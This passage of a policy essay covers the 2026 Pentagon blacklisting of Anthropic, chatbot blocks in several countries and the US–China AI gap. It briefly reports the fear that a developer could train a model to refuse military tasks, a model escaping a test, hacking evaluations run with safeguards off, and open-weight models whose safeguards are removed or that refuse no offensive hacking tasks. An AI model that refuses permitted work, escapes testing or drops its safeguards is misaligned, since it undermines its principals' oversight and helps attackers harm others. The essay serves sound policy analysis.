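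The Grok blocks are weaker evidence against the idea. Three countries that probably brought xAI little revenue got written promises from the company within weeks, but it was also under pressure in much richer markets. The promises may have required little extra work because xAI was already changing Grok for everyone. If Indonesia had been the only country to object, xAI might have left Grok blocked there.

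How far a concession spreads may depend more on market size. These blocks left the product on sale elsewhere, so a company can satisfy one country with a local version, as xAI offered to do in the Philippines, and keep selling the original in the others. The US order of June 2026, by contrast, led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide.

### Demands that a company can meet

The cases fit better with the idea that narrow demands succeed. OpenAI could write a notice and build a form in a few weeks without touching its model. X could give up three months of posts and still have years of others. DeepSeek could stop sending prompts to one company. But DeepSeek did not meet Italy's broader demand that it justify its whole handling of personal data under a law it did not accept.

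Italy's competition regulator later got a concession from DeepSeek with a smaller request. It had investigated whether the company gave users enough warning that its chatbot can make things up, and it closed the case around the start of 2026 after DeepSeek agreed to clearer warnings. Market size cannot explain why the result differed from the privacy case, since the company and country were the same. But DeepSeek may also have become more willing to deal with European regulators over the intervening year.

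The information campaign that Italy demanded from OpenAI fits the pattern less well. The demand was specific and OpenAI could easily have afforded it, but the deadline fell after the block had ended. A regulator that wants a company to do something should probably require the company to do it before lifting the block.

The demand on Grok was narrow too, but xAI met it only partly. Anyone can read a privacy notice to see whether it contains the required information, but to find out whether Grok still undresses people in images, a regulator has to try many different requests and repeat the tests whenever xAI changes the model. Indonesia promised continuous checks. If it published the results, outsiders could see whether xAI's safeguards kept working after the block ended.

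## What happens when the state wants fewer limits than the company?

Italy, South Korea and Indonesia restricted chatbots to make companies add safeguards. In early 2026 the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, instead told Anthropic to drop two limits on how the military could use its Claude models. When Anthropic refused, the department blacklisted it.

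### Two limits in a contract

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin, who heard one of the resulting lawsuits, recounts the history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and signed a contract with the company in July 2025 that was to run for two years. Its staff used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. The usage policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking, but it always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without a human making the decision.

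In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the military's AI platform. The department insisted on "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

The two limits were a weak restraint in practice. They existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not see the department's prompts or switch off a model once the department had it. If an officer had broken the policy, the company would probably never have known. The limits also barred things the department said it did not want to do. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", or in weapons that operate without human involvement, WFMD reported.

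The two sides still disagreed in substance, because "all lawful uses" could have included some of what Anthropic wanted to prevent. American agencies can buy phone-location and web-browsing records from data brokers without a warrant, and Anthropic objected to the bulk processing of such data, according to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* (2026). On weapons, a 2023 department directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban autonomous weapons, and a defence secretary can rewrite it.

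### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to make it supply Claude without the limits. Lin found the two threats hard to reconcile, since one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. The department could answer that depending on an unreliable supplier is itself a danger.

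Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as Defense six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on X. He also barred everyone who does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this ban would have stopped Amazon and Google, both military contractors, from renting Anthropic the computers it runs on. The government later conceded that no statute allowed the ban.

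Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, after he announced the result. The designation relied on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, which called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". Two days after the date on that memo, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### What a supply-chain designation does

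A designation lets the department exclude a supplier from contracts for sensitive systems and require other contractors to keep the supplier's products out of that work. It does not stop those contractors from using the products in other work, or other agencies from buying them. Hegseth used two laws that have similar terms for the danger but define it differently.

| | Section 3252 of title 10 | Section 4713 of title 41 |
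|---|---|---|
| Passed by Congress | 2010 | 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or otherwise manipulate it |
| Where Anthropic sued | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
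| Latest ruling | Judge Lin struck down the designation on 27 August | The court upheld the designation on 25 September, by two votes to one |

Congress wrote the 2010 law because it feared that foreign suppliers could slip malicious code into military systems. The department's 2012 instructions described the threat as foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements". The 2018 law followed alarm about the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky and the Chinese equipment maker Huawei. Neither concern has much to do with an American company that openly refuses a contract term.

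### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March. On 26 March Lin temporarily blocked Trump's order and Hegseth's actions under the 2010 law, but she left the department free to change suppliers by lawful means. On 8 April the appeals court declined to suspend the designation under the 2018 law, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reports. The United States was at war with Iran, and the judges did not want to manage how the military got its AI. They weighed that concern against what they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The appeals court was ruling on a separate request and did not overturn Lin's order, contrary to the eWeek timeline.

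In August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim and made her block permanent. The department had dropped its argument that Anthropic could secretly access models the military was already running, leaving only the claim that the department could not trust the company. Lin found that refusing a contract term in public is not sabotage, that Hegseth had not seriously considered milder measures, and that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first. She also held that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its speech.

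The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic trains Claude not to do certain things, and that the department reasonably feared the company might train it to refuse military tasks. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that he took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". Under that reading, Anthropic's motive did not matter. He had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the other law, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

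Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Her reading seems better. A general word at the end of a list that starts with sabotage usually means something similar to sabotage. Every AI developer also trains its models to refuse some requests, so on Katsas's reading the department could designate any of them if it doubted how their models would behave. The best evidence for Katsas's reading is that Congress wrote "any person" in 2018, after writing "an adversary" eight years earlier.

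The two courts' rulings on the statutes can both be right, but their free speech rulings are much harder to reconcile because they concern the same events. The appeals court thought Anthropic was designated because it refused the contract. The February ultimatum supports that view, since Hegseth demanded that the company sign, not that it stop speaking publicly. But in his memo, Michael cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason for the higher risk. Government lawyers also told Lin that the department would have worried about sabotage whatever the contract said, which makes it harder to argue that the contract was the only reason.

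On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would take the case, because it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. The court had not announced a decision on the request by 5 December.

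### What the other companies accepted

OpenAI announced its own deal with the department within hours of Hegseth's post. It accepted use for "all lawful purposes" but said it shared Anthropic's two concerns. The contract language it published barred its models from directing autonomous weapons where law or department policy already required human control. After criticism, OpenAI added a clause in early March against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. Amodei, whose company had just lost the department as a customer to OpenAI, told his staff that the arrangement was "safety theater".

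Elon Musk's xAI had already agreed to allow all lawful uses in classified work. In April, Google reached a classified agreement that reportedly allowed any lawful government purpose and gave Google no veto over operations.

These companies may have got some of the protection Anthropic wanted, since a contract that repeats a legal limit at least gives the supplier grounds to complain if the military ignores it. But a limit tied to existing law adds little where no law applies, and those were the cases Anthropic cared about. Some of the companies' own employees, at OpenAI and Google, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court, as did former military officers and a group of Catholic theologians.

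### Seven months to leave

On 5 October, after Hegseth's late-August deadline had passed, the department said that it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". People familiar with the work told the BBC that staff were still using Claude the week before the statement, including in operations against Iran, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. One of them said employees had used Anthropic's Mythos models throughout the dispute.

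Removing Claude took so long partly because it was part of Maven, the platform that the software company Palantir runs for the Pentagon to organise intelligence. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the delay showed such tools "are not just plug and play".

The long phase-out weakens the claim that Anthropic was an urgent threat, since a military does not usually keep using software in a war if it suspects the supplier of sabotage. It also supports the department's case in one way, by showing how dependent the military had become on a supplier whose terms it could not accept.

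### Who should decide how the military uses AI?

The department's strongest argument is that voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces but cannot remove Amodei. On this view, if Congress allows a use of force and the president orders it, a commander should not have to consult a software company's terms of service. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company", as quoted by MeriTalk.

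Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told the department in December to call them in real time if it wanted an exception. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* reports that Amodei has described the limits as covering "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making". Even if he is right, somebody has to decide whether a particular drone or database falls under the limits. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief for the department, makes this point about operational uncertainty in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer 2026).

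Anthropic's strongest argument is that a supplier may decline to sell. In 2016 the drug company Pfizer restricted sales of its products to keep them out of executions, although executions were legal in many states. Pfizer was not setting criminal justice policy by refusing. The argument is stronger for weapons than for surveillance. Anthropic knows how often Claude makes mistakes, and it said the model was not reliable enough to kill people without supervision, much as a manufacturer might refuse to certify a crane for a heavier load. Its objection to surveillance was also partly about errors, but mostly about a gap in the law that a software company has no special authority to fill.

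These arguments conflict less than the two sides' language suggests, because under either one the department can buy from someone else. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it do so, and Lin agreed that it could choose any vendor. Losing the contract would also have hardly hurt Anthropic. The whole contract could have paid at most $200 million, and by the second quarter of 2026 the company was taking in that much in less than two days.

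The designation went much further than ending a contract. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic because they were worried about being associated with the company, and Anthropic told the court it could lose billions of dollars of revenue in 2026. Its total revenue still grew quickly, but a smaller supplier that depended on military contracts would probably have agreed to the government's terms.

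The department has one good reason to want more than the right to stop buying. Much of its AI comes inside other companies' products, as Claude did inside Maven, so ending its own contract would not have removed the model. A narrow rule for contractors on sensitive systems would deal with that problem, so a ban on all commercial activity was far more than it required.

### Control by the executive and control by the public

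Hegseth and Trump made the decisions with little part for the public, although Hegseth presented the dispute as a choice between the American people and "unelected tech executives". Public control requires rules that are known and reviewable, while executive control requires only that officials under an elected president decide. Comparing who set each rule in the dispute, who could see it and who could overturn it shows the difference.

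| Rule | Who set it | Who could see it | Who could overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's two limits | The company's managers | The public knew the limits but could not check compliance | Anthropic; the department could also avoid them by buying elsewhere |
| "Any lawful use" clause | Hegseth, by memorandum | The public could read the memorandum, but not most of the contracts or the uses | Hegseth, the president or Congress |
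| Supply-chain designation | Hegseth, after Trump's order | The public saw the announcement at once, and the reasons only after Anthropic sued | Hegseth, Congress or a court |
| A statute on military AI | Congress and the president | Everyone | Congress, or a court if the statute is unconstitutional |

"All lawful uses" is a public rule only where Congress has legislated, though its reference to the law makes it sound like one everywhere. Where Congress hasn't legislated, the department can decide in secret which uses to allow. The main limit on autonomous weapons, for example, is a directive that the department wrote for itself.

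The designation received more judicial review than the June export-control order, which no judge examined. Anthropic got two full rulings, and the lawsuit forced officials to disclose the memo. But the review came late and covered only part of the decision. Judges considered whether Hegseth had the power to blacklist a supplier. They were not asked to decide, and did not decide, whether the military should use AI to watch Americans or choose whom to kill.

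### Are private limits any better?

A company is also unaccountable for the limits it sets. Nobody elected Amodei, and Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions in private talks without consulting outsiders. It could drop the last two next year for a large enough contract. If every leading developer adopted the same limits, a few executives would in effect be making national policy, and the military could not avoid those limits by changing suppliers.

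That is a serious objection to relying on companies to protect civil liberties, but a weaker reason to let the government punish a company that refuses. Anthropic's limits applied only to customers who had agreed to them, and three competitors were willing to sell without them. The customer could check the company's power by leaving, which worked, though it took seven months. A citizen whose location data the military has bought has no similar option.

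Some refusals by private companies will be foolish or self-serving. But a refusal can make a disagreement public, as this one did, and Congress can then resolve it.

### Which humans stay in charge

AI leaders had a related argument over whether people should ever hand decisions to superintelligent AI. Axios's *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (November 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will do so, and in many cases should. Altman and Alexandr Wang of Meta argued for keeping humans in charge. Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will, and said AI should stay subject to democratic processes, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (November 2026).

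Keeping humans in charge does not settle whether the decision belongs to a defence secretary who approves a secret surveillance programme or an executive who forbids one. Amodei's answer about democratic processes is more useful, although his company's two limits did not come from such a process either.

### What would settle it

The full appeals court or the Supreme Court could decide whether "manipulate" covers restrictions that a supplier imposes openly. If Anthropic won on that point alone, the department could still refuse to buy from it, and Congress could rewrite the definition. A ruling that officials had retaliated against the company for its speech would be harder to undo and would protect other suppliers more.

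A ruling on the designation would not determine what the military may do with AI. Congress would have to decide that. In 2024 the House passed a bill to stop law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying personal data that they would otherwise need a warrant to get, but the Senate never voted on it. In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced a bill that would require a human to authorise autonomous killing and would bar the department from using AI for mass surveillance of Americans. If a bill like that became law, "all lawful uses" would exclude much of what Anthropic refused to allow, and the department could accept the limits as law rather than as a supplier's terms.

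Congress might instead expressly permit autonomous weapons. The department would then have a much better claim to speak for the public. Anthropic could still decline to sell Claude for that purpose, and the courts would still have to decide how severely the government may treat a company for declining.

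## Does restraint in one country only move development elsewhere?

Any limit that Congress or an American court sets on AI will leave Chinese developers free to continue. Opponents of almost every American restriction therefore argue that it would end the United States' lead without making anyone safer. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, as saying that the United States is only six to nine months ahead of China and that "every month counts".

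The argument that restraint in one country only moves development elsewhere depends on the assumptions that Chinese developers are close behind, that they would keep going if American companies slowed down, and that their models can do what the restricted ones do. It applies to limits on building or releasing the most capable models. A local block like Italy's on ChatGPT takes away some customers but leaves the developer free to keep working.

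### How far behind is China?

Sebastian Raschka estimated in December that open-weight models were three months behind closed ones. He measures the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched or beat an open-weight model's score. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* explains that he uses one fixed version of an index combining many tests, because the usual index changes too often. The leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when it came out in early November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, only because a month had passed without a better open model.

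The scores can be misleading. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 8% below Claude Fable 5.2 on Raschka's index, but figures in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* put it 28% below on another index from the same testing company.

In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put open models six to seven months behind the frontier in hacking ability. The best open model on its tests was then GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. In July, the British AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had found a slightly smaller gap. Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, compared the length of the tasks that models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US*.

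| Comparison | Ability tested | Gap | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open and closed models | General (Raschka) | 3 months | December 2026 |
| Open and closed models | General (Epoch AI) | 4 months on average | January to May 2026 |
| Open and closed models | Long tasks (Mozilla) | 4.4 months | September 2026 |
| Open and closed models | Hacking (AISI) | 4–7 months | July 2026 |
| Open and closed models | Hacking (Epoch AI) | 6–7 months | October 2026 |
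| Chinese and American models | General (Epoch AI) | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 | Since 2023 |

These results can all be right, because a model can be three months behind in general and six months behind at hacking. They probably understate the American lead, since they count only publicly available models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the lead because OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models internal for longer than Chinese companies do.

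The gap in computing power looks much larger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has the computing power of 81,000 H100 chips. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. Epoch AI estimated the site's electrical power from satellite images, as it does for American data centres, and checked the result against the site's substation and backup generators. It estimated the number of chips from Huawei's sales.

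Two sites are a poor basis for comparing two countries. China has access to the equivalent of about 4.6 million H100s, according to figures from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. Horinger therefore has less than 2% of that total. The institute also estimates that the leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the leading Chinese ones.

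Based on past progress, the institute expects a 16-fold advantage in compute to put a developer only about 13 months ahead. The lead is this short because each further step in ability takes several times more compute than the last. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months. An American developer that gave up half its compute would lose roughly that much of its lead, if the past relationship held. It might not hold if AI began to do most of the research.

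### Would Chinese developers slow down too?

Chinese developers might have to slow down if American ones do, provided they rely on distilling American models, which means training their own models on the American models' answers. Distillation is common, and CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that companies often use it on their own models. For example, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

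American companies object when competitors distil their models without permission. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. That month three US security agencies also accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (September 2026). China denies the accusations.

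The Institute for Progress estimates that Chinese developers would trail American ones by 13 months without distillation, which cuts the gap by about 6.5 months. ChinaTalk thinks the full benefit of following close behind is a little larger, because Chinese developers can also buy older training data cheaply and copy methods that American companies have already tested. It estimates that without distillation and these other advantages, they would be 13 to 14 months behind instead of six or seven.

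The evidence for these estimates is thin. Chinese engineers' own improvements would also narrow the gap, so distillation would account for less of the narrowing. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, argues that distillation gives a new model a useful start in reasoning but is far from the main driver of Chinese progress. Kyle Chan made a similar point in testimony to a House committee, noting that Chinese laboratories publish real innovations that American researchers recognise. Both could be right and the institute could be too, since distillation could save Chinese developers six months even if they did most of the work themselves.

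If the estimate is roughly right, the effect of an American slowdown depends on its form. If American companies trained nothing new for six months, Chinese developers could keep learning from the models already on sale, and at their present speed they would almost catch up. To move ahead, they would have to find new methods themselves, with far less compute.

Suppose American companies kept training but released each model six months later than planned. Chinese developers who copy these models would also get them six months later, so the real lead would probably survive. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate without necessarily needing an agreement with China. That is a good argument for reviewing models before release. But delaying a release does not address accidents inside the company, and the Hugging Face breach began with an unreleased model.

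Amodei accepts that American companies cannot slow down by more than their lead. A single wait of 60 to 90 days fits within a seven-month lead, but his plan would repeat the wait with every new model, so the lost time could add up. He also wants to make the lead as large as possible first. Anthropic has argued that tighter controls on chips and distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, though the company would also gain commercially from weaker competitors.

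In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none had a clear answer. Without a number, "get ahead first" can justify putting off regulation forever.

A shortage of chips also holds Chinese companies back. According to ServerNews, Epoch AI expects the chips Huawei makes this year to have less than 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, it would reach about 11% of Nvidia's output. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei's chips do much less computing per unit of electricity than Nvidia's.

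Chinese companies have made up some of the difference by renting Nvidia chips in other Asian countries. The Commerce Department recently tightened the rules on such rentals, and Z.ai has reportedly postponed releases as a result. The United States can therefore slow some Chinese developers without their agreement, but probably not stop them.

### Can a Chinese model replace a restricted one?

For ordinary work, models developed elsewhere can often replace restricted ones. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, performed near the frontier at 40% lower cost, and companies could run it on their own machines, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). In Anthropic's own tests, an older Kimi model had also matched Fable 5 on the few tasks that prompted the June export order.

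Hacking is different. In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that free models had come so close to Anthropic's Mythos that restricting it no longer mattered. A month later, the British institute and the US testing unit CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a stronger model than any Uren could have considered. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) summarises the results.

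In one test, the models tried to exploit 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs website code. The best closed models ran code of their choice in about 20 cases, and Kimi K3 in none. Another test simulated a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours to break through. Kimi K3 got all the way through in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best closed models.

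These results overstate the difference for an attacker, because the testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the models' full ability. A criminal using the ordinary versions would face refusals and monitoring. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. An earlier open model, GLM-5.2, refused none of the offensive hacking or risky biology tasks that the safety non-profit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

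A weaker model can still do damage. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. Restricting the best American model would not have prevented that, but it could delay the most advanced attacks by roughly the length of the hacking gap, giving defenders several months to repair their software.

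### Copies that nobody can recall

Even Moonshot could not withdraw Kimi K3 after publishing its weights. An order could still remove the official download and stop later versions, but anyone with a copy could keep using it and remove its safeguards through further training. A power to halt an open model is therefore useful only before publication, and an American agency has no authority over publication in Beijing.

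Running a copy of a model takes much more hardware than storing one. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.5 terabytes, which fits on a cheap hard disk, but Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to serve the model. Most people will use it through a cloud company, which can log requests and cut off customers. A government can regulate the cloud companies on its own territory, which would stop some casual misuse but not a foreign intelligence service with its own data centre.

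In July the US government was reportedly considering limits on access to Chinese open models. The Little Tech Association, writing for 179 founders and member companies, asked the government to regulate dangerous uses rather than publication. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Nvidia sells the chips that run these models, but the point is sound, because a ban would mostly bind companies that obey the law, while attackers would keep their copies.

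### Allies and customers after June

The June export order gave other countries a reason to look for alternatives to American AI. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, France's president said that Europe's governments could not rely on AI that might disappear from one day to the next. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this to satellite navigation, where the United States never cut its allies off from GPS, but the possibility helped persuade Europe to build its own system, Galileo.

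Matching the best AI models would be harder than building Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system. A navigation satellite works for years, while a leading model falls behind within months, and catching up takes more money each time. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI. About 70% of the national AI projects in one index have a foreign partner, usually an American one, so many would still depend on decisions made in Washington.

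Rich allies are funding their own AI capacity. Britain has committed £2 billion to expand public computing twentyfold by 2030, and British companies are training an open-weight national model on the Isambard-AI supercomputer. That machine draws about 5 megawatts, and a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much power. Japan is paying for selected domestic models as a fallback, and the EU's planned gigafactories will run on imported chips. Much of this spending began before June, so it is weak evidence that the allies were reacting to the order.

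Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to use at least two suppliers, preferably from different producing countries, and to keep an open model on computers in their own country. They estimate that such computers would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, which most governments can afford. But the best open models are Chinese, so an American order meant to keep technology from foreigners could lead allies to rely more on China. Beijing could also stop Chinese companies from publishing new models, though it could not withdraw those already published.

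Developers were already using Chinese models heavily. In August, seven of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI services, were Chinese models with open weights. The June order may have contributed to their popularity, but so did their low prices.

### Washington and Beijing

China's leaders have their own reasons to fear advanced AI. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that hostile forces could use it to threaten the country's political system. Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI, China Closes the Technology* (2026) reports that he named Claude and GPT as models that could help people find and "weaponize" software flaws. American officials gave much the same reason for restricting Anthropic's models in June.

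That shared worry has not produced much trust. Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique at talks in July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026). US policy on chips has been mixed. In January Washington began considering licences for selling some powerful Nvidia chips to China, but it later tightened the rules on renting them abroad. Trump opposes any strong regulation of AI, so he is unlikely to propose a joint pause.

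A narrower agreement looks more realistic. The American and Chinese governments could warn each other when a model escapes a test, or agree to stop companies from publishing the weights of models that pass a set level of hacking ability. China already approves chatbots before launch and could extend that system to weights. But each government would have to give up something useful, because American companies also publish open models and the two countries spy on each other's networks.

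### Testing the claim

The crackdown on distillation may show how much Chinese developers depend on American models. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%. If that reduction lasts, the gap should grow by several months over the next year if the Institute for Progress is right, and hardly change if Beren is right.

The new limits on renting chips complicate this test because they could also widen the gap. Comparing DeepSeek with Z.ai would help, since DeepSeek is moving to Huawei chips and the rental limits should hurt it less. If both fell behind by the same amount, distillation would be the more likely cause.

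Researchers could more easily check whether development literally moves abroad by tracking where companies put new data centres and where their staff go after a restriction. Of 100 Chinese-born or Chinese-educated AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025, according to research that Qian cites. A sharp fall in that share after an American pause would support the claim that restraint moves development abroad.

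An agency that restricts a model could test for substitution by running the same dangerous tasks on every leading open model the day the restriction begins, then repeating the tests each month. The results would show how long the restriction delayed access to those capabilities. The June order lasted 18 days, too short to reveal much about the wider claim, because researchers measure the gap between the two countries in months.
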